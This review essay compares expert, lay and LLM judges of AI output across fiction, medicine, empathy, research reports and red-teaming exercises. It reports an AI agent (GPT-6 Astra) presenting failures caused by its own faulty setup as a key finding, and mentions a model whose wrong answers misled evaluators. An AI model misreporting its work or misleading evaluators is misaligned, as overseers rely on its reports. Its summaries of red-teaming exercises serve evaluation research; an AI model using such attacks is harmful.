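The 28 writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The 131 lay judges came from Prolific, and all had been to college and were born in the United States or Britain. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority vote in each group decided the result.

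| Share of pairs in which the majority chose the human passage | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Against prompted AI: writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against prompted AI: style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Against fine-tuned AI: writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Against fine-tuned AI: style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, but when the AI was fine-tuned, they chose its passage as better written in 62% of pairs. According to the paper's abstract, lay judges consistently preferred AI. That is true of writing quality, although they only slightly preferred the prompted AI passages, and on style they marginally favoured the human writers.

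*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports on the same experiment and should not count as a second one. It has the same 28 writers and writing task, and its first version also had 131 lay readers. A later version has 516 lay readers, with 19 or 21 judging each pair, so it adds better evidence about lay opinion.

Lay readers preferred AI more clearly in the larger panel. They favoured even the prompted AI on writing quality, though they still had no preference on style. On the quality of the fine-tuned passages, their odds of choosing the AI were 5.42 times their odds of choosing the human, compared with 1.87 times for the experts. In the smaller panel, lay and expert judges had not differed significantly after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared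 human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's.

All three models date from 2024, so the experts' dislike of prompted AI may not extend to current models. The passages were also too short to test plot or character development.

### The reasons judges gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked lay judges and experts to justify each choice in two to five sentences. Lay judges often chose a passage because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. When they called a passage moving or powerful, they seldom explained why. Experts wrote more (an average of 126 words, compared with 79) and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives, imagery and sentence structure.

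Sometimes an expert and a lay judge noticed the same feature but disagreed about its value. An expert praised one passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, which helped portray the character as a millennial who spends too much time online. A lay judge had to reread that passage, found its conversational style hard to follow, and chose the passage in simpler language.

Experts and lay judges could also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one pair of passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay judge both preferred the one by the fine-tuned AI. The expert liked the rhythm of its repeated sentence structure, while the lay judge quoted a sentence about a wild berry and called it a beautiful image.

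The experts gave more detailed reasons, but they may have relied on surface cues too. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through a program that detects AI writing. Among the prompted passages, the higher the program's score, the less the experts liked the passage, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. The program recognised 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the experts preferred. The fine-tuned passages may have been better, or the experts may have been using clichés and other habits of AI writing as a shortcut, which stopped working once those habits disappeared. When the researchers later told the expert writers which passages were AI, one admitted to looking mainly for readability.

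Experts agreed with each other much more than lay judges did. Their kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the original lay panel. Effort may explain part of that difference. Experts earned $75 for comparing the quality of ten pairs, while the general readers in the later version earned about $15 an hour.

### Leniency and surface cues

Lenient raters who add a point to every score make all systems look better than they are but still put them in the right order. Raters who rely on surface cues such as clear prose can rank a clearer system above a more accurate one. Asking raters to choose between two answers removes the effect of leniency but not the effect of surface cues.

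Generous scoring and the clarity of the AI answers may both have affected the medical ratings. The raters called at least 81% of each kind of answer valid, which left little room to mark down the weaker ones. They also said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' and gave the AI answers higher average scores for validity, trust and completeness.

Shekar and colleagues did not directly test whether the raters mistook clarity for accuracy. They found no significant differences between the AI and doctors' answers in length, emotional tone or score on a standard readability formula, so these measures do not explain why the AI answers were easier to understand. One possible reason is that several of the doctors' answers are disjointed or contain typing errors, which a readability formula would not measure.

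### Where lay raters matched experts

Lay raters can match experts on some questions, as Snow and colleagues found when raters scored the emotions in headlines. The most similar question in Kumar and colleagues' study is whether a reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern.

The replies came from mental health forums on Reddit. Eight workers from the freelance marketplace Upwork trained for up to an hour and received feedback on 100 practice annotations. One worker then scored each reply for whether it expressed these feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. The workers' agreement with the experts' median score was 0.70, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. The comparison favours the workers somewhat, because the median of three experts is steadier than one expert's score.

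The same workers did worse when they judged whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and feelings. Their agreement with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. One reply asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts considered this a weak attempt because it was superficial and left the task of giving support to the person or their friends, but the crowdworker gave it the highest score. This may be because telling a good question from a superficial one takes more training than recognising warmth, which most people can probably do from everyday experience.

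On three other questions, the crowdworkers agreed with the experts at least as well as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. This was a low standard on two of the questions, where agreement between experts was only about 0.3. Those two asked whether a reply was easy to understand and whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. The third asked whether the reply was relevant, and there the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was 0.56, compared with 0.49 between experts.

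In a study by Kumar and colleagues, trained Upwork workers matched the experts on two of the three questions. The evidence is therefore more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that training crowdworkers does not close the gap with experts. No untrained group scored the same replies, so the effect of the training is unknown.

In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, people often failed to express the empathy they felt, but they reliably identified replies that met accepted criteria for empathic communication as more empathic. This goes against the 2025 study's speculation that people who cannot write a highly empathic message may fail to recognise one. The result is still compatible with the 2025 findings if lay raters can tell which reply is better but score most replies too generously.

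Lay and expert panels also gave similar verdicts on how well the fine-tuned AI imitated an author's style. The lay panel chose the AI passage in 80.0% of pairs and the expert panel in 81.1%. Individual lay judges often disagreed with one another (kappa of 0.22), so taking the majority vote of five probably helped. The two panels may still have differed on many pairs, since these percentages guarantee only that both chose the AI in at least 61% of pairs.

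### Error or difference of taste

A lay rater's disagreement with an expert is an error only if something other than the expert's taste can settle the question. In medicine, the facts about whether a treatment works usually can, so a rater who calls a wrong answer valid has made a mistake. Physicians' labels are an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong, but they are meant to describe a fact. Satisfaction scores describe the rater's preference, so a rater who finds a clear answer more satisfying than a muddled one has not made a mistake, even if the clear answer is wrong.

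In the empathy study, whether differences between crowdworkers and experts reflect lay errors depends on what they were rating. Transcripts largely show whether a supporter gave unsolicited advice or asked questions. Experts typically agreed with each other on these points at 0.69, while crowdworkers agreed with experts at only 0.33 on advice and 0.43 on questions. Many of those differences are probably lay errors.

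Other questions asked raters to predict how a reply would make the other person feel, and on these the experts may have been the ones who were wrong. One of the datasets includes ratings from the people who described their problems and received the replies. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers' scores were closer to these people's ratings than the experts' scores were (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11).

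Kumar and colleagues caution that the people receiving support and the crowdworkers may have agreed because both gave high scores to be polite. Weighted kappa counts a difference in overall score level as disagreement, so two generous groups can agree well even if they differ about which replies were best. Still, if the aim is to predict how a reply makes someone feel, that person's own report is a more natural reference label than a professor's score.

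Literary quality may have no reference label to check ratings against. The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study had similar training, and two of them said in interviews that creative writing programmes push students towards a particular way of writing. The human passages also came from this group, so the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI may partly reflect a taste for work by people with similar training. Their high agreement does not rule this out, since a shared education would also produce agreement.

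Lay readers' ratings may be more useful to a publisher who wants to know what will sell, because those readers are closer to the book-buying public, while an editor of a literary magazine might have good reason to prefer the experts' ratings.

Style is easier to check, because judges can compare each passage with the author's original. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. That complaint is a matter of taste if it is about writing quality, but it would be a mistake to use it as a reason for calling the passage unlike Wallace.

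## Reviewers who know the field but are not specialists

A reviewer with general knowledge of the field, such as a doctor judging an answer from another specialty, can check facts that a lay rater has to take on trust. Few researchers have compared such reviewers with specialists on the same AI output. The results suggest that these non-specialists can choose between a good answer and a poor one but are less reliable at finding the errors in each.

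### Choosing the better answer and finding the errors

Doctors at Hannover Medical School in Germany can send questions about medicines to a drug information centre, where physicians and pharmacists draft a reply and a senior physician approves it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 consecutive questions from 2023 and also put them to ChatGPT 3.5. Nearly all the questions concerned a particular patient, and about half involved drugs that might affect each other.

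Three doctors then compared the two answers to each question without being told which was which. The "beginner" had one year as a resident (a doctor training in a specialty) in internal medicine and clinical toxicology. The "advanced" evaluator had four years as a resident in internal medicine. The "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years of experience.

| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
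|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the centre's answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found factual errors in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found factual errors in the centre's answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The three doctors agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943) but poorly on which answers contained factual errors (0.486). Part of the 0.486 comes from all three finding more errors in the chatbot's answers than in the centre's, which they could do without agreeing on which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

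Nobody independently established which answers were wrong, so the expert's verdict is the closest thing to a reference label. The expert found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32, and the advanced evaluator in 23. If the expert was always right, the advanced evaluator accepted at least 16 of the 39 wrong answers, a false approval rate of at least 41%, and the beginner accepted at least 7, a rate of at least 18%. Each resident's rate is higher if that resident flagged any answers that the expert passed.

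The residents did worse on the centre's answers. The expert found errors in 12 of them, the beginner in four and the advanced evaluator in five, so by the expert's standard each resident missed more than half. These numbers are small, and the evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error, so what counted as an error was a matter of judgement.

Omissions may also be harder for a non-specialist to notice. Two other investigators picked out the most serious errors made by the chatbot and the centre. The chatbot had described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, which most doctors would probably catch. The centre's worst errors were omissions, such as not warning that a patient taking aspirin with the anticoagulant tinzaparin was at greater risk of bleeding. A reviewer has to know that this warning is needed to notice that it is missing.

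The study had only one evaluator at each level of experience, so it cannot show how error-finding improves with experience. Krichevsky and colleagues write that detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert's results fit that claim, but the beginner found more errors in the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did. Training in toxicology may have helped the beginner, or the beginner may have been stricter. All three evaluators also co-wrote the paper.

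The three doctors' near-perfect agreement on the better answer is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems, because they may have preferred some of the centre's answers partly for being recognisably human. Each doctor could tell which answers an AI had written at least 98.6% of the time. The chatbot's answers also had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's.

The alpha of 0.943 also depends on how an analyst records the choices. Only three of the 210 choices went to the chatbot. If the analyst records each choice as "centre" or "chatbot", two evaluators would agree about 97% of the time by chance, and alpha is about zero. The published value matches the result of recording, for each of the 140 answers, whether an evaluator preferred it. Each evaluator then prefers half of the answers, so chance agreement is only 50%.

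### The same reviewers nearer to and further from their specialism

A better comparison would have the same people judge questions closer to and further from their specialism. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations.

They were checking an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores such reports on four measures:

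- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany

The judge's overall score is the average of the four.

The human annotators were four people with doctorates and one with a master's degree, recruited through Upwork. In the "near-expert" condition, four of the five, all computer scientists, each picked five existing questions in or near their area. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. For each question, an annotator spent about 90 minutes reading reports from three systems, rating them on the four measures and ranking them by preference.

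A ranking of three reports gives three pairs, so there were 60 near-expert pairs from 20 questions and 75 deep-expert pairs from 25 questions. The annotator and the LLM judge agreed on a pair if both favoured the same report or both called it a tie.

| Agreement between annotators and the LLM judge | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (annotator's preference and judge's overall score) | 65.0% | 57.3% |
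| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that depth of expertise has a significant effect, and that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. Their samples are too small to support much of this. The near-expert figure of 65.0% is 39 of 60 pairs, and the deep-expert figure of 57.3% is 43 of 75. Even if every pair were independent, the two percentages would have to differ by about 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference in the table is 11 points. The pairs are not independent, because each question supplied three of them and only four or five people made all the judgements.

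The conditions also differed in ways other than expertise. The deep-expert condition had an extra annotator, a mathematician, and its annotators had written the questions themselves. They knew what they hoped to learn from the answers, which another specialist in the same subject would not, and this could easily affect their ratings of relevance. The near-expert condition also differed less from the deep-expert one than its name suggests, because annotators prioritized questions within their expertise over those merely near it.

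Hwang and colleagues also lost access to Elicit, a commercial research assistant, and used another AI system in its place for the deep-expert condition. Elicit's reports had caused much of the disagreement between the annotators and the LLM judge. In a larger experiment with 600 pairs and randomly assigned questions, the judge ranked Elicit second of six systems and the annotators ranked it fifth. Leaving out Elicit raised overall agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%. Replacing it would therefore tend to raise agreement in the deep-expert condition, so the fall in overall agreement is more surprising and the rise in agreement on relevance is less surprising.

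The researchers suspect that they caused some of the trouble with Elicit by converting every report to the same format, which differed from Elicit's usual one. If so, presentation influenced even annotators with doctorates, as it appears to influence lay readers.

The annotators' preferences were also a poor indicator of their views on particular qualities. In the near-expert condition, preference matched the judge's coverage score on only 25.0% of pairs. When annotators rated coverage directly, agreement was 58.3%. A reviewer's choice of the better report is therefore weak evidence of whether the reviewer noticed what was missing from it.

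### Deferring to the LLM judge

The stronger evidence for an effect of expertise comes from a follow-up on relevance. Hwang and colleagues selected the ten questions in each condition on which the annotators and the judge had disagreed most. They then asked the annotators to reconsider 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant, and showed them the judge's reasoning where available. The annotators could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

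They kept their own answer 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. But they switched to the judge's answer more often on near-expert questions, and called the difference subjective more often on their own questions. The conditions differed significantly (*p* = 0.004), although that calculation treats the 151 decisions as independent when at most five people made them.

It makes sense that people are easier to persuade about subjects they know less well. An explanation can supply a detail the reviewer missed, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, or lead the reviewer to abandon a correct answer. The study does not distinguish between these effects because nobody determined which passages were irrelevant. In experiments described in a later section, training on human approval produced a model whose wrong answers misled students and experienced readers.

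### Why agreement with an LLM judge is not accuracy

Suppose an LLM judge is right about 70 of 100 answers. If reviewers are rated by how often they agree with the judge, a reviewer who copies it will score 100 despite being right about only 70 answers, while a reviewer who is right about all 100 will score 70.

The judge in Hwang and colleagues' study probably accepted some claims that the cited sources did not fully support. In a separate check, 15 researchers in AI and language technology assessed 80 claims from the reports along with the sources cited for them. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher had not.

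If the researchers were right, a reviewer who skims the sources and gives most claims the benefit of the doubt will agree with this judge more often than a careful reviewer will. That matters for citation recall, where agreement was 63.3% in the near-expert condition and 53.3% in the deep-expert condition. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs. The specialists may have caught unsupported claims that the judge missed or demanded more support than the task required, and the percentages don't show which. For the same reason, the rise in agreement on relevance does not show that specialists judge relevance more accurately.

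Agreement also depends heavily on which systems are being compared. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at pairs from a high-ranked and a low-ranked system, two annotators agreed with each other 73.1% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with annotators 83.7% of the time. For two of the best systems, which were close in quality, agreement was 55.3% between annotators and 43.4% between the judge and annotators. The reviewers were no less skilled in the second comparison, but the choice was harder.

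The Hannover doctors had an easy comparison to make. GPT-3.5 and a specialist hospital service answered complicated questions in German, and the evaluators gave GPT-3.5's answers a median score of 2 out of 5 for quality of information, compared with 5 for the hospital service's. Their agreement on the better answer is weak evidence that a resident could choose correctly between two current models, whose answers may differ much less.

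### Disagreement among experts

Specialists, whose verdicts have served as the standard so far, often disagree with each other. In Hwang and colleagues' larger experiment, two annotators judged each pair and gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of them. In many of the other cases, one annotator declared a tie and the other chose a winner. The annotators also valued different things. One annotator's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall and relevance, so two annotators could agree about every strength and weakness of a report and still rank it differently.

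Those questions were randomly assigned, so the annotators often worked outside their specialism. Jafari and colleagues instead had three psychiatrists work within their own field, rating 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

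The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the values to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still not good by the same convention.

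The worst result was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

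In interviews, the psychiatrists also showed broader differences. A's first concern was whether a reply could hurt someone. B, the third psychiatrist, cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by making them close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, information the model usually cannot get.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement cannot resolve their disagreement. The boundaries scores only partly support this. If the scoring guide had specified whether an explicit reminder was required, much of the gap between A and C would probably have disappeared. But the psychiatrists would then have agreed more because the guide's author had decided the question for them, perhaps wrongly. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings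 after they had finished, so some of their reasons may be rationalisations. As in Hannover, only one psychiatrist represents each outlook.

An intraclass correlation can be low even when raters' scores are close, because it also falls when the replies are similar in quality and there is little real variation to detect. Across the kinds of risk that Jafari and colleagues studied, the psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.46 to 0.60 points on the five-point scale. That is less alarming than the correlations suggest, though the gap on boundaries was much larger, where Rater A averaged 3.8 and Rater C averaged 2.1.

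In the paper's detailed results, the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (average deviation 0.602) than about those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), although the abstract states that replies about suicide and self-harm divided them most. Both figures were well above the 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit disorder, so the psychiatrists did disagree more about some of the most dangerous situations.

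The researchers also describe Rater C as both the strictest about quality and the most worried about harm. The second claim depends on what the harm scores mean, which the paper explains in two opposite ways. In its description of the scoring guide, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its analysis, a higher harm score means more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies less harmful than the other two raters did.

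Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to say how well a domain-familiar reviewer has done. If a general practitioner scored every reply 3 for boundaries, they would be too strict compared with Rater A and too lenient compared with Rater C. A study with only one psychiatrist would have reported one of these findings without showing that the other was possible. The Hannover study has this weakness because its expert standard is a single pharmacologist, but many of its questions have factual answers. Actrapid is an insulin regardless of a doctor's clinical philosophy, so a reviewer who accepts that it is a painkiller is wrong even if several experts accept it too.

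### Grading work by an employer's own standard

Reviewers can avoid some of this difficulty by judging whether work is good enough for a specific purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a scoring guide based on what Epoch expects of its employees, where a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. The reference label is therefore Epoch's own standard for acceptable work, which its staff are well placed to apply.

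The October 2026 test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back for revision. The 35% the models missed may also contain the harder requirements.

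One of the errors came from a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (their token budget), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader with a general knowledge of AI could easily accept that finding, since models do fail at tasks. Someone who runs such experiments would be more likely to ask whether the setup had caused the failures.

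Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The index and the hand grading measure different things, so a model can lead the index and still fail the hand-graded tasks. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score automatically, while Epoch's work includes open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models generally did worse. But the hand-graded test is small and comes from one employer. Hand grading also doesn't always separate models more finely than the index does. In October, it rated Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra equally, while the index had Astra slightly ahead.

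Epoch's staff count as experts on Epoch's tasks, so the results do not show how an outsider with general knowledge of AI research would have scored the same work.

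## Non-experts designing and running tests

Most raters judge answers to questions that someone else chose. A person who runs a test also has to decide what to check, question the system and record the result. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the test, even if the tester scores the answers well.

### Choosing what to check

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and five language models wrote for the same tasks. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. The lay users were five people who had been helped by a dietitian or nutritionist and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person and model wrote criteria for three requests in their field, such as advice on a breakfast cereal or a hint for a half-solved equation. They wrote criteria first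 from the request alone, then again with three AI answers to it.

The dietitians applied professional standards. One required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A language model generated a requirement for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars but set no limit on them.

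| Average number of nutrition criteria, before → after reading the answers | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

The lay users wrote no criteria about diet safety at either stage. Yet one of the AI answers recommended diets that the researchers call potentially harmful, and a dietitian added a criterion in response that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling. A lay tester using the lay users' criteria would have had no reason to fail that answer. In maths, the lay users wrote no criteria about mathematical concepts and few about procedure.

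Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users emphasize clarity and format more than experts do. In nutrition, that was true only until the experts, who were dietitians, saw some answers. They then wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandable wording as the lay users did.

The language models' criteria covered what the request explicitly asked for, but the criteria they wrote after reading the answers mostly described those answers. For example, one teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model added a criterion that rewarded a breakdown of the next steps. An answer will tend to meet criteria taken from it, even if it contains mistakes.

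Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output. Language models can draft basic checks at the same stage and help turn vague wishes into statements a grader can apply. Lay users come in later, when developers test the system's usability, and experts return to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows.

This order saves expert time, but it may lose some of what lay users offer, since their interest in formatting stood out most before anyone had seen an answer. Nobody has tried the full sequence. The study did not test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores. Each group had five people in each field, so the averages could easily change with different participants.

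### Questioning the system

Good criteria don't help if the tester's questions never expose the failure. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured how much the results depend on who is asking. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. These two sets of answers were the reference labels.

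The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, imagined having the symptoms and decided what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
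|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in under 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

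As the table shows, part of the loss occurred because the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than they did alone. This was partly because participants left out information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final answers were hardly better, with 38.7% of the listed conditions being relevant.

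Expert-written tests tend to miss both problems. A doctor who writes an exam question has already decided which symptoms matter and included them, and only the model's answer is scored. Real patients have to decide what to mention without knowing what is important, and then choose between the model's suggestions. When Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 related questions from medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a scenario where participants scored below 20%.

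Having a language model play the patient did not solve the problem either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, and their success on a scenario did not predict people's success on it.

The lay participants exposed these failures by making mistakes they didn't notice. Only the doctors' reference labels showed that the conversations had gone wrong. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", so a satisfaction survey might have missed the problem. The trial is therefore good evidence for including lay people in a test, but not for letting them decide whether the system passed.

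The participants were not ill, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might recover much of the missing information, but its developers would need to test it with people to find out.

### Searching for harmful behaviour

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, usually by getting it to produce something harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) described an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 paid crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to "behave badly". The workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful.

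The attempts were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers made some 80% of them, and some workers reused a single template, changing a word or two each time. The researchers observed no attempts involving computer code, although the models had been trained partly on it. A few Anthropic employees, who had a better idea of how the models worked, tested them informally and found a type of successful attack that was missing from the workers' data.

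Later exercises recruited people for reasons other than low cost. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in hiring and dating. After 20 minutes of training, the participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice. They struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success, often by drawing on their own experiences.

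The work also upset the participants, whose distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session. Afterward, they believed others saw their group less favorably than they had thought before. Five of the 20 had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

Public competitions are much bigger. The company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which entrants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 specified harmful actions.

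| Exercise | Attempts | Successful | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers | 38,961 | about 35% | The worker's own rating of having made the chatbot say something bad |
| Kim and colleagues, people who face the stereotype | 82 | 63%, with another 17% ambiguous | The participant's own rating of the output as harmful |
| Gray Swan, open competition | 1.8 million | 3.4% | Getting an agent to perform one of the 44 harmful actions |

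These percentages can't be used to rank the testers, because the exercises differed in the models tested, the failures sought and how attempts were counted. Kim and colleagues showed that people can turn experience of prejudice into effective tests, but without a comparison group of outsiders, they could not show that these people do so better than anyone else.

Governments have also invited the public to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference, which is a practical way to find skilled testers without asking for credentials.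 Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events give meaningful results, but they report no success rates.

Singapore's media authority, IMDA, has chosen its testers according to the risk. For a 2024 exercise on stereotypes, it brought in experts on culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries, who produced over 1,000 successful prompts, and then opened the challenge to the public, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people took part in all. For a 2026 exercise on applications leaking data, IMDA used more than 80 experts from fields including AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics. This division makes sense because people can recognise an insult to their own group without training, but may not know where an application keeps its data.

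### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers each read 1,000 of the conversations, they and the original worker agreed poorly on how successful the attacks had been. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker's rating.

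Some answers were also beyond the crowdworkers' knowledge. A person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb can't tell whether the instructions would work without knowing something about explosives. The researchers did not know which workers had such knowledge.

Automatic evaluators can give different attack success rates for the same responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automatic evaluators from this literature on the same 1,040 responses from two older models. The evaluators' estimates of the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% for each model. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and got 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

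All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, but they considered nearly all of those harmless. They disagreed on 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher labelled as successful attacks.

Two evaluators disagreed about which model was safer. One missed many cases where a model complied with requests for fake news and fake reviews. The other had no category for misinformation and flagged many refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

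The human labels are only a rough standard because they come from one person. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who can check code may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. This matters in red teaming because one exercise often covers many kinds of harm.

### Local knowledge

Local people know what their neighbours ask, which an outside expert may have to guess. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* to test health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They first interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer needs. Fifteen paid native speakers then wrote 810 questions, and 23 native speakers rated three models' answers.

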